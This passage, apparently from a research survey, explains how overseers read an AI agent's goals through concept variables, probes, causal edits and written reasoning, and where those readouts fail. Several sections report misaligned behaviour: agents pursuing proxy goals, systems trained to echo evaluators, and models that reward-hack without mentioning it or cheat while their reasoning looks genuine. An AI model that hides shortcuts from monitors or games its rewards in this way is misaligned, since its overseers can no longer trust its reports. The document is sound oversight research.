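
Sen Sharma and colleagues looked for other paths in their language model by cutting off information. They first blocked nearly all the attention heads in the upper layers, except 122 goal heads, from reading the description of the next subtask. The model still wrote the right code most of the time, so these heads are close to sufficient. They then blocked the 122 goal heads instead. Performance again stayed largely intact, and it fell sharply only when they blocked 250 heads.

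The 122 heads can therefore carry the goal, but the model doesn't need them, because other heads can carry it instead. An overseer who watched only those 122 might miss a goal that reached the output through others. A redirection test wouldn't reveal this, because it shows only that one path works.

A holding test on the delivery robot has to distinguish between the two places where information could be hidden. Engineers look for a side channel by fixing the exact value of the destination variable and varying everything else. They look for leakage by keeping the displayed label the same and varying the exact value, for instance between 0.97 and 0.91 for "pharmacy", to see whether the robot behaves differently.

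As with the leakage scores, the engineers should compare whole trips, not single turns. The robot's final stop and its detours should not depend on the colour of a light or the type of parcel. But the engineers can vary only the things they think of, so hundreds of daytime tests could miss a side channel that is active only when the robot carries a full load at night.

### Why a passed test is not proof

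A leaky variable can respond correctly to edits. In the junction example, the "heading for the charger" variable is 0.9 when the short corridor is free and 0.8 when it is blocked. If an engineer sets it to 0.9 while the corridor is free, the robot drives to the charger and the variable passes the redirection test. The test reveals the hidden code only if the engineer makes the same edit with the corridor blocked. The robot then heads into the blocked corridor, whereas a robot that was really going to the charger would take the other one.

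Almudévar and colleagues trace the problem to the editing procedure, because overwriting a raw score also changes whatever else the variable encodes. On photographs, correcting several concepts could even make an ordinary bottleneck perform worse, while their minimal bottleneck gained more from corrections. The methods performed about the same on the animal photographs, where every model leaked little information beyond the concepts.

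Hard values avoid this problem, but an edit can still produce a combination that never occurred in training. If the robot has only gone to the charger with a low battery, training did not determine what f should do with "charger" and a full battery. The robot might then drive to the charger for reasons unrelated to why it normally goes there.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a worked example. A small network receives four numbers and has three units, each of which is zero unless its input is high enough. The network answers "A" if the sum of the units is positive. The A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the B inputs are (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). On A inputs, either the first or the second unit is active. The third unit is zero for both A inputs and both B inputs.

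A common way to turn a B into an A is to add the average A minus the average B, which here is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The network then outputs "A", as intended. But the first two units are zero, and the output comes entirely from the third, which no natural input activates. When Grant and colleagues moved the edited input back to the nearest mixture of real A inputs, the network no longer output "A".

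They also describe edits whose side effects stay dormant. In an extended version of the example, the edited network answers "A" until a separate context signal passes 0.75, then switches to a third answer, "C". Without the edit, the signal would have to reach 1 to produce "C". A redirection test run with a weak signal would appear to succeed perfectly, so they recommend repeating edits in different contexts and reporting how far the edited states are from natural ones.

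That distance is a poor warning sign. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models and made about 1.4 million edits. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts, so they didn't affect the models' normal answers, and switching them off showed which edits relied on them. One task was to change the pronoun after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". Among the edits that produced the expected pronoun, two common distance measures scored 0.21 to 0.46 at telling the right mechanism from the wrong one, where 0.5 is chance, so the edits that worked for the wrong reason were, if anything, closer to natural states.

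Liu and Chen did better by looking at what happened after the edit. They limited each later neuron to the range it shows when the model gives the same answer naturally, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the hidden pathway drove individual neurons out of their usual range. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, the score fell to 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A refined version recovered part of the drop, but they consider this case unsolved.

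The way researchers choose an edit affects the risk. Liu and Chen tested a popular method that adjusts the edit until it gives the expected answer. When they planted the more visible kind of hidden pathway, 81% to 100% of the method's successful edits on the pronoun task worked mainly through it. Such cases were rare in models without planted pathways. At most 0.8% of successful edits in the GPT-2 and Pythia models depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when the researchers barred the method from using the model's genuine signal.

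This gives a labelled variable an advantage. Engineers know where it is and which values it takes, so they can overwrite it directly instead of searching for an edit that happens to work. They still need real trips to compare with the edited ones. They can arrange trips to the charger or the loading bay whenever they like, but if the robot has never pursued a goal in ordinary operation, they have no record of what it would do with that goal.

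## Labels that cannot tell a goal from its proxy

A robot can pass correction, redirection and holding tests and still pursue a goal other than the one shown on its screen. Suppose the hospital's charger has always stood at the far end of the basement corridor. The robot may have learned to drive to the charger, or to the end of the corridor, which is a proxy for the intended goal. Both goals produce the same trips, so every trip is labeled "charger", whether the label comes from the dispatcher's order or the robot's final stop.

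| Situation, battery low | Label | If the goal is the charger, the robot drives to | If the goal is the end of the corridor, it drives to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day shift | "charger" | the end of the corridor | the end of the corridor |
| Night shift | "charger" | the end of the corridor | the end of the corridor |
| Electricians have moved the charger to the loading bay | none yet | the loading bay | the end of the corridor |

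More labels from the first two rows don't help. If A and B are the two goals, the labels change the odds between them as follows:

P(A | labels) / P(B | labels) = P(A) / P(B) × Π P(labelᵢ | A) / P(labelᵢ | B).

Every label has probability 1 under both goals, so each factor in the product is 1. The odds between the two goals are therefore the same after 10 million labels as before the first. Which goal the robot ends up with then depends on which one its network learns more easily.

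The destination variable can still carry no hidden information, steer the robot and have no side channel around it. It also passes a redirection test, because a robot whose variable is set to "charger" drives to the end of the corridor, where the charger is. Only the name on the screen is wrong, and the overseer doesn't find out until the first day the charger is somewhere else.

### What behaviour can reveal

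Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, give a measure of this limit. They developed it for a person whose goal an assisting robot can't see, but it suits any agent with an observer. Goal revelation is the information that a trajectory ξ, the sequence of states from a starting state s, gives about the goal G:

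Rev(s) = I(G; ξ | s) = H(G | s) − H(G | ξ, s).

If the robot's two candidate goals are equally likely at first, the uncertainty H(G | s) is 1 bit. A trip from either of the first two rows reveals 0 bits, and a trip from the third reveals the whole bit. A label inferred from the trajectory can't contain more information about the goal than the trajectory does. A label copied from the dispatcher's order records the goal the robot is supposed to pursue, which may differ from its actual goal.

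Ruiz-Serra and colleagues split the uncertainty that remains after watching into two parts:

H(G | ξ, s) = H(G | Z, s) + H(Z | ξ, s),

where Z is the behaviour that the goal induces. The first part is aliasing, when different goals induce the same behaviour, as with the charger and the corridor. The second is ambiguity, when different behaviours lead to the same trajectory, for instance because a broken lift stops the robot on the ground floor whatever its destination. If a hundred goals induce only two behaviours, watching can reveal at most 1 bit, although picking out one goal in a hundred takes 6.6.

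The simulations used random one-step environments with five goals, where the initial uncertainty was 2.32 bits. On average, ambiguity hid 1.69 bits and aliasing hid only 0.14. But every outcome in those environments was a separate goal, which leaves less room for proxies than there is in a hospital.

### Coins, cheese and keys

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first demonstrations of agents that learned a proxy in this way. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal other than the one that training rewarded. If an agent instead gets stuck or falls into a pit, they call it a failure of capability.

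Their best-known example is CoinRun, a platform game with a coin worth 10 points. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they placed it randomly, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end. Similarly, a simulated mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

Another agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials. A fourth agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which used up a key, and trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the surplus keys were worthless.

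The reward function was correct in all these cases, but the training levels lacked a particular kind of variety. The game generated a new level for every episode, but the coin's position never varied. Once 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the agent did much better on coins in new places. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins only in the last fifth of the level also collected coins anywhere else. The mouse needed more variety. When Langosco and colleagues widened the region where the cheese could appear, the mouse kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

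The agents in these experiments had two parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that predicts future reward during training. In CoinRun, the actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to a particular location. Where engineers put a readout therefore matters, because a goal variable attached to the critic could name something that the actor doesn't pursue.

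### How many separating situations are enough

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%, a range that extends well below the 2% in the earlier result. A level is distinguishing if a policy that is best for the proxy can fall short on the true goal. In a non-distinguishing level, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the true goal, so training there never discourages the proxy.

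Their first theorem shows why a small share of distinguishing levels may not be enough. Suppose the total reward in a level lies between 0 and 1, and a share α of the training levels is distinguishing. A policy that pursues the proxy loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average reward is within α of the best possible. Training never finds the exact optimum. If it stops within ε of the optimum, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at a policy that pursues the proxy.

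They trained agents in three kinds of maze and tested them only on distinguishing levels. The last column gives the share at which ordinary training, which draws levels at random from a fixed mix, began to produce agents with the right goal.

| Maze | Most training levels | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese elsewhere | about 10% |
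| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | about 1% |
| Keys and chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well in ordinary levels but competently pursued the proxy in levels that distinguished it from the goal. Much longer training helped only slightly in the dish maze.

The alternative they propose chooses training levels by regret, the gap between the best possible reward in a level and what the current policy gets there:

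G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where θ is the level, V is the expected reward and the maximum is over all policies π′. A policy that runs to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't, so an adversary looking for high regret keeps serving levels of the second kind. A policy that sees the whole level could in principle have zero regret everywhere. If training brings the worst-case regret within ε of that, the policy is within ε of the best on any mix of levels, however rare the distinguishing ones were at first. This is their second theorem.

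In practice the adversary has to find the levels and estimate the regret. One method replays training levels with high estimated regret, and another also makes small changes to them. In the corner maze, all versions worked with 1% distinguishing levels, and some with fewer. The method that edits levels was robust in all three mazes at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, but only when a separate program calculated the best possible reward for each level. When it had to use the highest reward the agent had earned in each level instead, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests, because the agent rarely earned a high reward in those levels by chance and the estimated regret was therefore too low.

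These agents received a correct reward in every level, and none had a labelled goal variable. If the hospital labels a random 1% of its trips and the charger is out of place on 1% of trips, only one trip in 10,000 is both labelled and informative. The experiments don't show how many such labels a goal variable would need, but they suggest that the hospital should look for trips with the charger out of place, or arrange them, before it pays for more labels. Gradient routing used few labels, but its task was easier because the diamond and the ghost were on different squares in every episode.

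### Which goal an agent learns when the training leaves it open

If nothing in training separates two goals, it would help to know which one the network tends to learn. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using 108 agents, each trained on a different sequence of tasks. Each agent learned to reach one object in a maze, such as a red cross, and most then learned to reach a second. The goals were twelve objects, made from three colours and four shapes. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including new colours and shapes, for 100 episodes per pair.

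Training had not determined how the agents should choose between two objects, but their choices were orderly. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to give each object a score for each agent. In 89.7% of the other pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually counted for more than colour, but colour had counted for more with the yellow gem and the red line, so engineers can't assume that the same kind of feature always dominates.

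Goals from the first task also survived the second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and the new feature less than it would have otherwise. Brown and Young explain this with a model that describes an agent by ten numbers, w, instead of its 4.8 million network weights. An object with features φ has the value φ · Sw, where the matrix S represents how easily the network learns each feature. Training on a goal changes w just enough to bring the value of that goal up to a fixed target 1/τ:

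w_new = w + [(1/τ − φ · Sw) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

For example, suppose that S has 2 on its diagonal for shapes, 1 for colours and zeros elsewhere, and that the target is 1. (These numbers are invented.) The formula then gives these values:

| Training | Cross | Diamond | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Red diamond only | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.36 |

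After both tasks, the red diamond has a value of exactly 1, as training requires, and the red cross has a value of 1.16. An agent like this would perform perfectly on its current task but slightly prefer its old goal whenever the two appeared together. Every label collected during the second task would be "red diamond".

With 57 shared settings, the model predicted the choices of 298 agents better than the alternatives the study tried. Settings fitted only to agents with one task also predicted the choices of agents with two. But a version that ignored the order of the tasks did almost as well, so the model may not capture the effect of order properly. All the agents had the same type of network and training algorithm, and the study ran each sequence of tasks once. The lesson for the hospital is that the labels should cover whatever the robot was trained to do before its present job.

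### What readable concepts add

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes a proxy that was discovered without altering the game. Its agents, called SCoBots, use two layers of concepts. The first layer lists the objects in an Atari game and their properties, such as position. The second applies fixed formulas to them, such as the distance between two objects. A small network learns to play from these values, and a decision tree trained to imitate the network then replaces it.

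In Pong, the tree for one game state showed that the agent chose its move from the vertical distance between its own paddle and the opponent's, and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game moves the opponent's paddle up and down to follow the ball, and their heights have a 99.6% correlation. Delfosse and colleagues then tested the agents in a version where the opponent still plays but is invisible.

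| Agent | Score in ordinary Pong | With the opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Network that sees the screen | 16.4 | about as bad as random play |
| SCoBots with all concepts | 17.2 | about as bad as random play |
| SCoBots without the opponent | 17.5 | can still play |

Removing the opponent from the list of objects before training corrected the problem without lowering the score in the ordinary game. In that game, random play scores −20.7 and the two agents scored 17.2 and 17.5, too close to show that only one of them followed the ball.

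The network that takes the screen as input had the same fault, but importance maps, a common method of explanation, did not reveal it. These maps highlight the parts of an image that influence a decision, and they marked both paddles and the ball, as expected of an agent that plays properly.

Measuring concept accuracy would not have revealed the fault either. The object positions came almost without error from the game's memory, so the variables for the ball and the opponent were both correct. The proxy was in f, the part that turns concepts into moves. People found it because f was a readable tree and they knew enough about Pong to see that the rule was wrong. The correction worked because the opponent is a separate object that the agent can do without. The hospital can't correct its robot the same way, because it can't remove the end of the corridor from the robot's map.

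Kangaroo has a related problem: the reward itself favours the wrong goal. The player is supposed to climb to a captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. SCoBots without guidance scored 2,777 and didn't complete the level. With an extra reward for progress towards the joey, they scored 4,050 and completed it.

Such corrections can also introduce new proxies. In a skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues first rewarded the agent for being close to the flags it was meant to pass between. The agent learned to stop near them, so the researchers had to add a reward for speed.

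A tree that imitates a network may not behave like the network, so reading it can mislead. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) avoids this with SYMPOL, which trains the tree directly from reward. Its trees averaged about 50 nodes after pruning, few enough to read. In the DistShift test, the agent must cross a small grid to a goal square without stepping into lava. The goal is always in the top right corner and the lava never moves. SYMPOL's agent scored 0.939, close to the 0.951 of an ordinary network.

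The agent's tree contained no rule for reaching the goal. The agent followed the wall by keeping an empty square on its left, and it avoided lava. In this layout, that was enough to reach the goal. As expected from the tree, the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava was moved, and so did agents with unreadable networks. After retraining on random layouts, the new tree had rules for recognising the goal and stepping onto it, and the agent solved the random layouts shown in the paper. These are example runs with no average score, so they show that the correction can work but not how reliably.

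In both cases, people learned which situation to test by reading the policy. This may be the most useful way a concept layer helps against proxies, since there are far too many possible situations to test them all. It requires both labelled inputs and an f that people can read, and a tree for a hospital robot might need many more than 50 nodes.

### Learning to predict the evaluator

Even when every label is correct, the labels also fit a proxy, which is whatever the person supplying them would say. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a certain kind of training can't rule this proxy out. They study an AI system that is meant to report what it actually believes when it answers questions, including questions about things its developers can't observe.

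In their set-up, the system gives an answer D about some variable Y. An evaluator E, which can be a person or a program, makes its best guess from what it observes, and the system earns a reward of 1 if D matches that guess and 0 otherwise. An honest system gives the value of Y it considers most probable, while an "evaluation simulator" gives the answer it expects from the evaluator.

For example, an engineer might label pieces of code as correct or faulty, and get all of them right. A system trained on these labels could learn to recognise either faulty code or code that this engineer would call faulty. The difference appears only when code has a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

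The result rests on these assumptions:

- The system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so a question means the same to both, and the system isn't mistaken about what it observes directly.
- The reward depends only on things the developers can observe, which excludes the system's beliefs.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in the training situations but does make some in at least one other situation.
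- The training is "indifferent", meaning that, for all the developers know, it may produce any system that performs optimally in the training situations.

The central lemma applies to goals in general. Friedl and colleagues call a training environment ambiguous between two objectives, U and Ũ, if the same policies are optimal for both in every training situation. The proof has four steps.

1. Consider a system that is optimal for Ũ in every situation, including those outside training.
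2. In the training situations it is also optimal for U, because the environment is ambiguous.
3. Indifferent training may therefore produce it.
4. If the best policies for Ũ do very badly by U in some new situation, the system will pursue the wrong goal there with its skills intact.

For the impossibility theorem, U rewards the true answer and Ũ rewards agreement with the evaluator. The two rewards are the same as long as the evaluator is right. Training may therefore produce an evaluation simulator, and no number of further correct evaluations from the same situations would prevent it.

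The problem is worse if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict. Agreeing with the evaluator then earns more reward than telling the truth, so every optimal system is a simulator. Situations that separate a goal from its proxy therefore help only if they are labeled correctly. For example, if the charger has moved and an annotator who doesn't know this labels a trip to the end of the corridor "charger", the system is trained on the proxy instead of the goal.

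The theorem shows that honesty isn't guaranteed, which is a much weaker claim than that honesty is unlikely. The result depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, which comes close to assuming that training favors none of the candidates. But Brown and Young's maze agents had strong and fairly predictable preferences. Real training may favor honest answers or simulation, and the theorem doesn't establish which.

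The same argument applies to the robot's destination variable if a person watching the corridor cameras labels it. The variable may come to represent where the robot is going, or where that person would think it is going based on the footage. If a trolley blocks the camera, the screen could show the destination that someone with a blocked view would guess.

### What would escape the result

Developers can remove the ambiguity by creating situations in which the goal and its proxy differ and the right label is known. Engineers can plant faults in code, so that they know the right answer even where an evaluator would miss it. The hospital can move the charger and take the label from the electricians' record of its new location. Regret-based training would also look for situations like these, but Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in them, and they note that real reward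 functions may be wrong in exactly these rare cases. The theorem still applies if training leaves out any situation in which the evaluator would be wrong.

Another way is to make the evaluator's mistakes unpredictable. The two objectives differ only where the system would predict, from what it observes, a wrong answer from the evaluator. If the destination variable's network g never receives the corridor camera's pictures and can't infer what they show, it can't learn to reproduce the errors that a blocked camera causes.

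Training could also be changed to distinguish a goal from its proxy. Friedl and colleagues suggest using feedback from interpretability methods, which examine the inside of a network. Concept supervision also trains an internal variable, but its loss only compares that variable with a label, so a variable that predicts the annotator's label has the same loss as one that represents the goal. Feedback would have to depend on how the network computes the variable's value. For instance, it could penalise a destination variable that changes when somebody covers the corridor camera even though the robot's route stays the same.

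A test that separates two possible goals can still leave a third that fits the agent's behavior. Langosco and colleagues noticed that their CoinRun agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level instead of simply moving right, and ran further experiments to distinguish the two. If the hospital moves its charger to the loading bay, the green light on the charger moves too. A robot that drives there may have learned to find either the charger or the light, and the engineers will need to test it again with the light covered to know which.

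## Goal readouts in language model agents

The delivery robot has a destination variable because engineers built one and collected labels for it. Agents built on language models rarely have such a variable. Suppose the hospital also uses a language model as its dispatcher, which reads requests from the wards, checks the stock and decides which robot goes where. It receives instructions as text, writes out some reasoning, and then issues an order. No part of its network is labelled "current goal". To find out what goal it is pursuing, the overseer can fit a probe (a small classifier) to the finished model's activity, ask for a model trained with labelled concepts, or read the reasoning.

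### A map inside a language model

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* applied probes to GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI. The model saw a square grid, 7 to 15 cells wide, as text and had to reach a goal cell one step at a time. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity just before and just after its written reasoning. A probe took this activity and the coordinates of one cell, and predicted whether the cell held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Repeating this for every cell produced a map of the grid.

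A two-layer probe classified about 70% of the cells correctly, and 75.7% on its best grid size. It correctly labelled 83% to 99% of the goal cells, depending on grid size, but often labelled neighbouring cells as goals too. When the researchers kept only the most probable cell, it was on average less than two steps from the true goal, even on the largest grids. In the hospital, this would be enough to tell the pharmacy from the loading bay, but perhaps not ward 5 from ward 6.

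A linear probe scored 39.1% on the grids where the two-layer probe scored 75.7%. A weighted sum of the activity is therefore not enough to recover the map, and a more powerful probe might be computing part of the answer itself. The researchers checked for this in a related experiment, in which decoders of three sizes predicted the agent's next ten moves all at once. A decoder that was solving the maze itself should improve with size, but the largest was not consistently better than the smaller ones.

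### How well the map explains the moves

To test whether the agent acted on this map, the researchers compared its moves with the best moves on each decoded map. On average, 82.5% of the agent's moves were optimal on the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded one. The researchers conclude that in many failures the agent was still heading for the goal but had an inaccurate picture of the grid.

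But the agent's moves fit the real grid slightly better than the decoded map, with about 87% of them optimal on the real grid. The researchers suspect that choosing a single cell for the goal discards the model's uncertainty. With three to ten candidate positions, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid, although a longer list also makes any move more likely to be right for at least one candidate. Chance could also explain part of the 57.9%, because in open space two of the four directions usually lead closer to a goal.

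The probes' map accuracy fell from 75% before the reasoning to 60% after it, while a two-layer decoder's accuracy in predicting the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, where guessing would give 25%. The decoder predicted exact sequences of five or more moves better from activity before the reasoning, although it got only 7.3% of the five-move sequences right. To learn the dispatcher's destination, an overseer should therefore probe it before it reasons, and to learn its next step, afterwards.

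The model may still have been tracking the goal despite the drop in map accuracy. The probes read only a few positions in the text, and the model could still attend to the grid and to its own reasoning.

### A decodable goal need not be the one in use

Training a probe changes only the probe, whereas training a concept bottleneck on labels changes the model itself. An advantage of probes is therefore that their training doesn't push the model to make its activity match the labels. But the model's decisions need not depend on the activity that the probe reads. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) point out that a probe can be perfectly accurate even if the model doesn't use the probed information. They add that other researchers' probes have recovered information with high accuracy even from randomised representations.

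In the grid, the places where probes could read the model's activity were not the ones that controlled the agent. The researchers overwrote the model's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. This had no effect when they did it at a single layer, at the kind of position where the probes read. The moves changed only when they overwrote every layer at once, and only at the text of the grid or at the position just before the move. They describe these experiments as preliminary. Sen Sharma and colleagues had more success redirecting a language model, but they had to edit 250 attention heads.

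Another weakness of the probe's labels is that they record the goal square described in the prompt. A high score therefore shows that the model has registered its instructions, but the model may also be pursuing something else. In another test, the researchers added a key to the grid but no door. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When there were two equally short paths to the goal and one held a useless key, the agent picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

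The map probe had no label for keys, so it could have shown the goal square correctly while the agent made a detour for the key. The earlier example of the robot that collects empty crates has the same problem. Retraining the probe with an extra label is easier than retraining the agent, but somebody first has to notice the detour.

### A language model with 33,000 labelled concepts

Madsen and colleagues at the company Guide Labs instead build concepts into the model during training. Their 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, fills in masked words a block at a time. A concept layer sits between the main network and the final step, which scores the possible words.

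For *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*, Guide Labs built a pipeline called Atlas because people could not label the training text by hand. Atlas extracted hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and trained an annotator to apply these to any text. It labelled over a trillion tokens, close to the 1.2 trillion in the model's main training run. The labels are therefore dense, but they come from a machine and apply to whole chunks of text. A label means that the concept is present, but a missing label means "unknown", so missing labels can't show that a concept variable is active where it shouldn't be.

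The labelled concepts are only part of the layer. According to Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B*, the model also has about 100,000 concepts that it discovered without labels, and a residual that holds whatever is left. In the terms used for classifiers, it is a hybrid model with a very large side channel. The score ℓ of a possible word y is a plain sum:

ℓ_y = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y),

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the contribution of the residual.

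Suppose the dispatcher is about to write "pharmacy", and the word's score of 2.8 is the sum of 2.0 from the labelled concept "medication", 0.5 from an unlabelled concept and 0.3 from the residual (the numbers are invented). Removing "medication" lowers the score by exactly 2.0. Madsen and colleagues say an explanation has "agreement" when the stated contribution predicts the effect of an edit. Most models have to be tested for agreement, but it is guaranteed here because the score is a sum of the contributions.

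Agreement doesn't guarantee that the concept's name is right. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable called "sports" that also holds hidden information about gender. The variable's contribution to each word would still be exact, but its name would describe only part of what the variable encodes. They therefore treat this leakage as a failure of meaning, separate from failures of cause and effect.

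That distinction helps with an objection from a forum post, also titled *Steerling-8B*, which warns that training concepts' activity to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. The objection is wrong about this architecture, because every active concept adds to the score. However, the same training could still produce concepts that affect decisions but have misleading names.

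### What the concept layer covers

The labels reduced Steerling-8B's performance only slightly. Its average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. Adding the layer reduced performance by a small, fixed amount across a thousandfold range of compute. Larger models also did better on four measures, none of which tests for leakage: they predicted the concepts more accurately, separated labelled from unlabelled representations more cleanly, relied less on the residual, and matched their concept variables more closely to the labels.

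Guide Labs also tests edits in *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), which traces a harmful answer to the concepts behind it and then suppresses those concepts while the model is running. In one example, the prompt had led the model to give instructions for explosive devices. This is a redirection test, so it can't show whether the model could still produce a similar answer through its 100,000 unlabelled concepts or the residual.

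For an agent's goals, the larger problem is that the labels describe the text, and the same text can serve different goals. The labelled concepts include topics such as state elections and features of style such as sarcasm or a formal tone. If the dispatcher writes about a shortage of morphine, the concept "controlled drugs" will probably be active whether the dispatcher is trying to order more or to hide that some is missing. Even 33,000 labelled concepts could therefore cover almost none of the agent's goals.

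The concept layer sits after the main network, so each word's score has to pass through it. But information from earlier words reaches later ones inside the main network, so a plan could guide a hundred words without ever passing through the concept layer as a plan. The exact arithmetic also applies to only one word at a time. If an edit changes the first word of an order, the sum doesn't predict how the rest of the order changes.

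### Written reasoning as a readout

A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is the text it produces before it answers or acts. This text needs no concept labels because its words already have meanings, and it can include goals that nobody listed in advance. If the dispatcher writes that it will send a robot through the store room to fetch empty crates, the porters learn about a goal that isn't among the values the robot's screen can show.

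Training normally includes no loss that compares a model's written reasoning with what the model is doing. It rewards reasoning that leads to a good result, and any account of the model's goals is a by-product. If training also rewards or punishes the content of that reasoning, the text can change without the behaviour changing.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

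The analysis is in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main passage. The run was small and not part of any released model. The 61% refers to how often terms related to reward hacking appeared. Over the same period, solution features typical of reward hacking became 26% more common. An overseer who counted those terms would have reported a large improvement while the behaviour got worse.

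If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Most hacks would still have been visible in the reasoning, so the readout had become less reliable but was still useful. In a comparable run where whatever applied the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from only two runs.

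Keeping the penalty away from the reasoning is a precaution similar to blocking the reward's influence on g in a concept bottleneck, but it may not be enough. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning can become less revealing even when nothing in training penalises it.

### How much the reasoning tells about the action

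Anwar and colleagues measure the link between reasoning and behaviour with conditional mutual information:

I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z).

X is the prompt, Z is the reasoning, and O is the output, which for an agent is its action. The measure is how much reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the action for someone who already knows the prompt.

The formula looks like the leakage measure for labelled variables, but here a high value is desirable because the overseer has the whole text, so anything in it that predicts the action could be useful.

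A high value is still not enough for monitoring. Suppose that for a certain order the dispatcher sends the robot directly or via the charger, equally often, and by the left or right lift, also equally often. The uncertainty about the action is 2 bits. If the reasoning always names the lift and never mentions the charger, I(O; Z | X) is 1 bit, yet an overseer who wants to know about the detour learns nothing. Anwar and colleagues express this by splitting the measure in two:

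I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | Y, X),

where Y is the property that the overseer cares about. In the example, the first part is 0 and the second is 1.

They also prove a limit on how much the reasoning can help. If δ is the gain in accuracy that the best possible monitor gets from reading it, then

δ ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X)),

with the information in nats. If the reasoning gives 0.02 nats about the detour, it can raise the monitor's accuracy by at most 20 percentage points. For a full bit, or 0.69 nats, the limit comes to 118 points, so the formula is informative only when the reasoning reveals little.

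Real monitors also make mistakes. Anwar and colleagues distinguish an information gap, when the monitor can't tell from the reasoning what the model will do, from an elicitation error, when the monitor would misjudge the action even if it knew what the action was. They expect elicitation errors to be the larger problem for current models. Using the model as its own monitor removes the information gap by definition, but the hospital would then be relying on the dispatcher to judge its own actions.

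The measure can also serve as a reward during training. For each prompt, the model writes several pieces of reasoning and an output for each. An output earns more if it is likely after its own reasoning and unlikely after the others:

rᵢ = (1 / |oᵢ|) × [log π(oᵢ | x, zᵢ) − log (1/n) Σ_k π(oᵢ | x, z_k)].

Here |oᵢ| is the length of the output and n is the number of samples. With two samples, an output that has probability 0.9 after its own reasoning and 0.1 after the other sample's reasoning gets a reward of ln(0.9 / 0.5), or 0.59, before dividing by length. If it has probability 0.9 after both, the reward is zero because the reasoning made no difference. This method doesn't require people to label goals or a monitor to judge the text.

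In one experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model solved hard maths problems for which any negative answer counted as correct. When training rewarded it for satisfying a monitor as well as for its answers, it learned to cheat while writing reasoning that looked genuine. Adding the information reward made it cheat less and its reasoning more transparent.

### Revealing a strategy or replacing it

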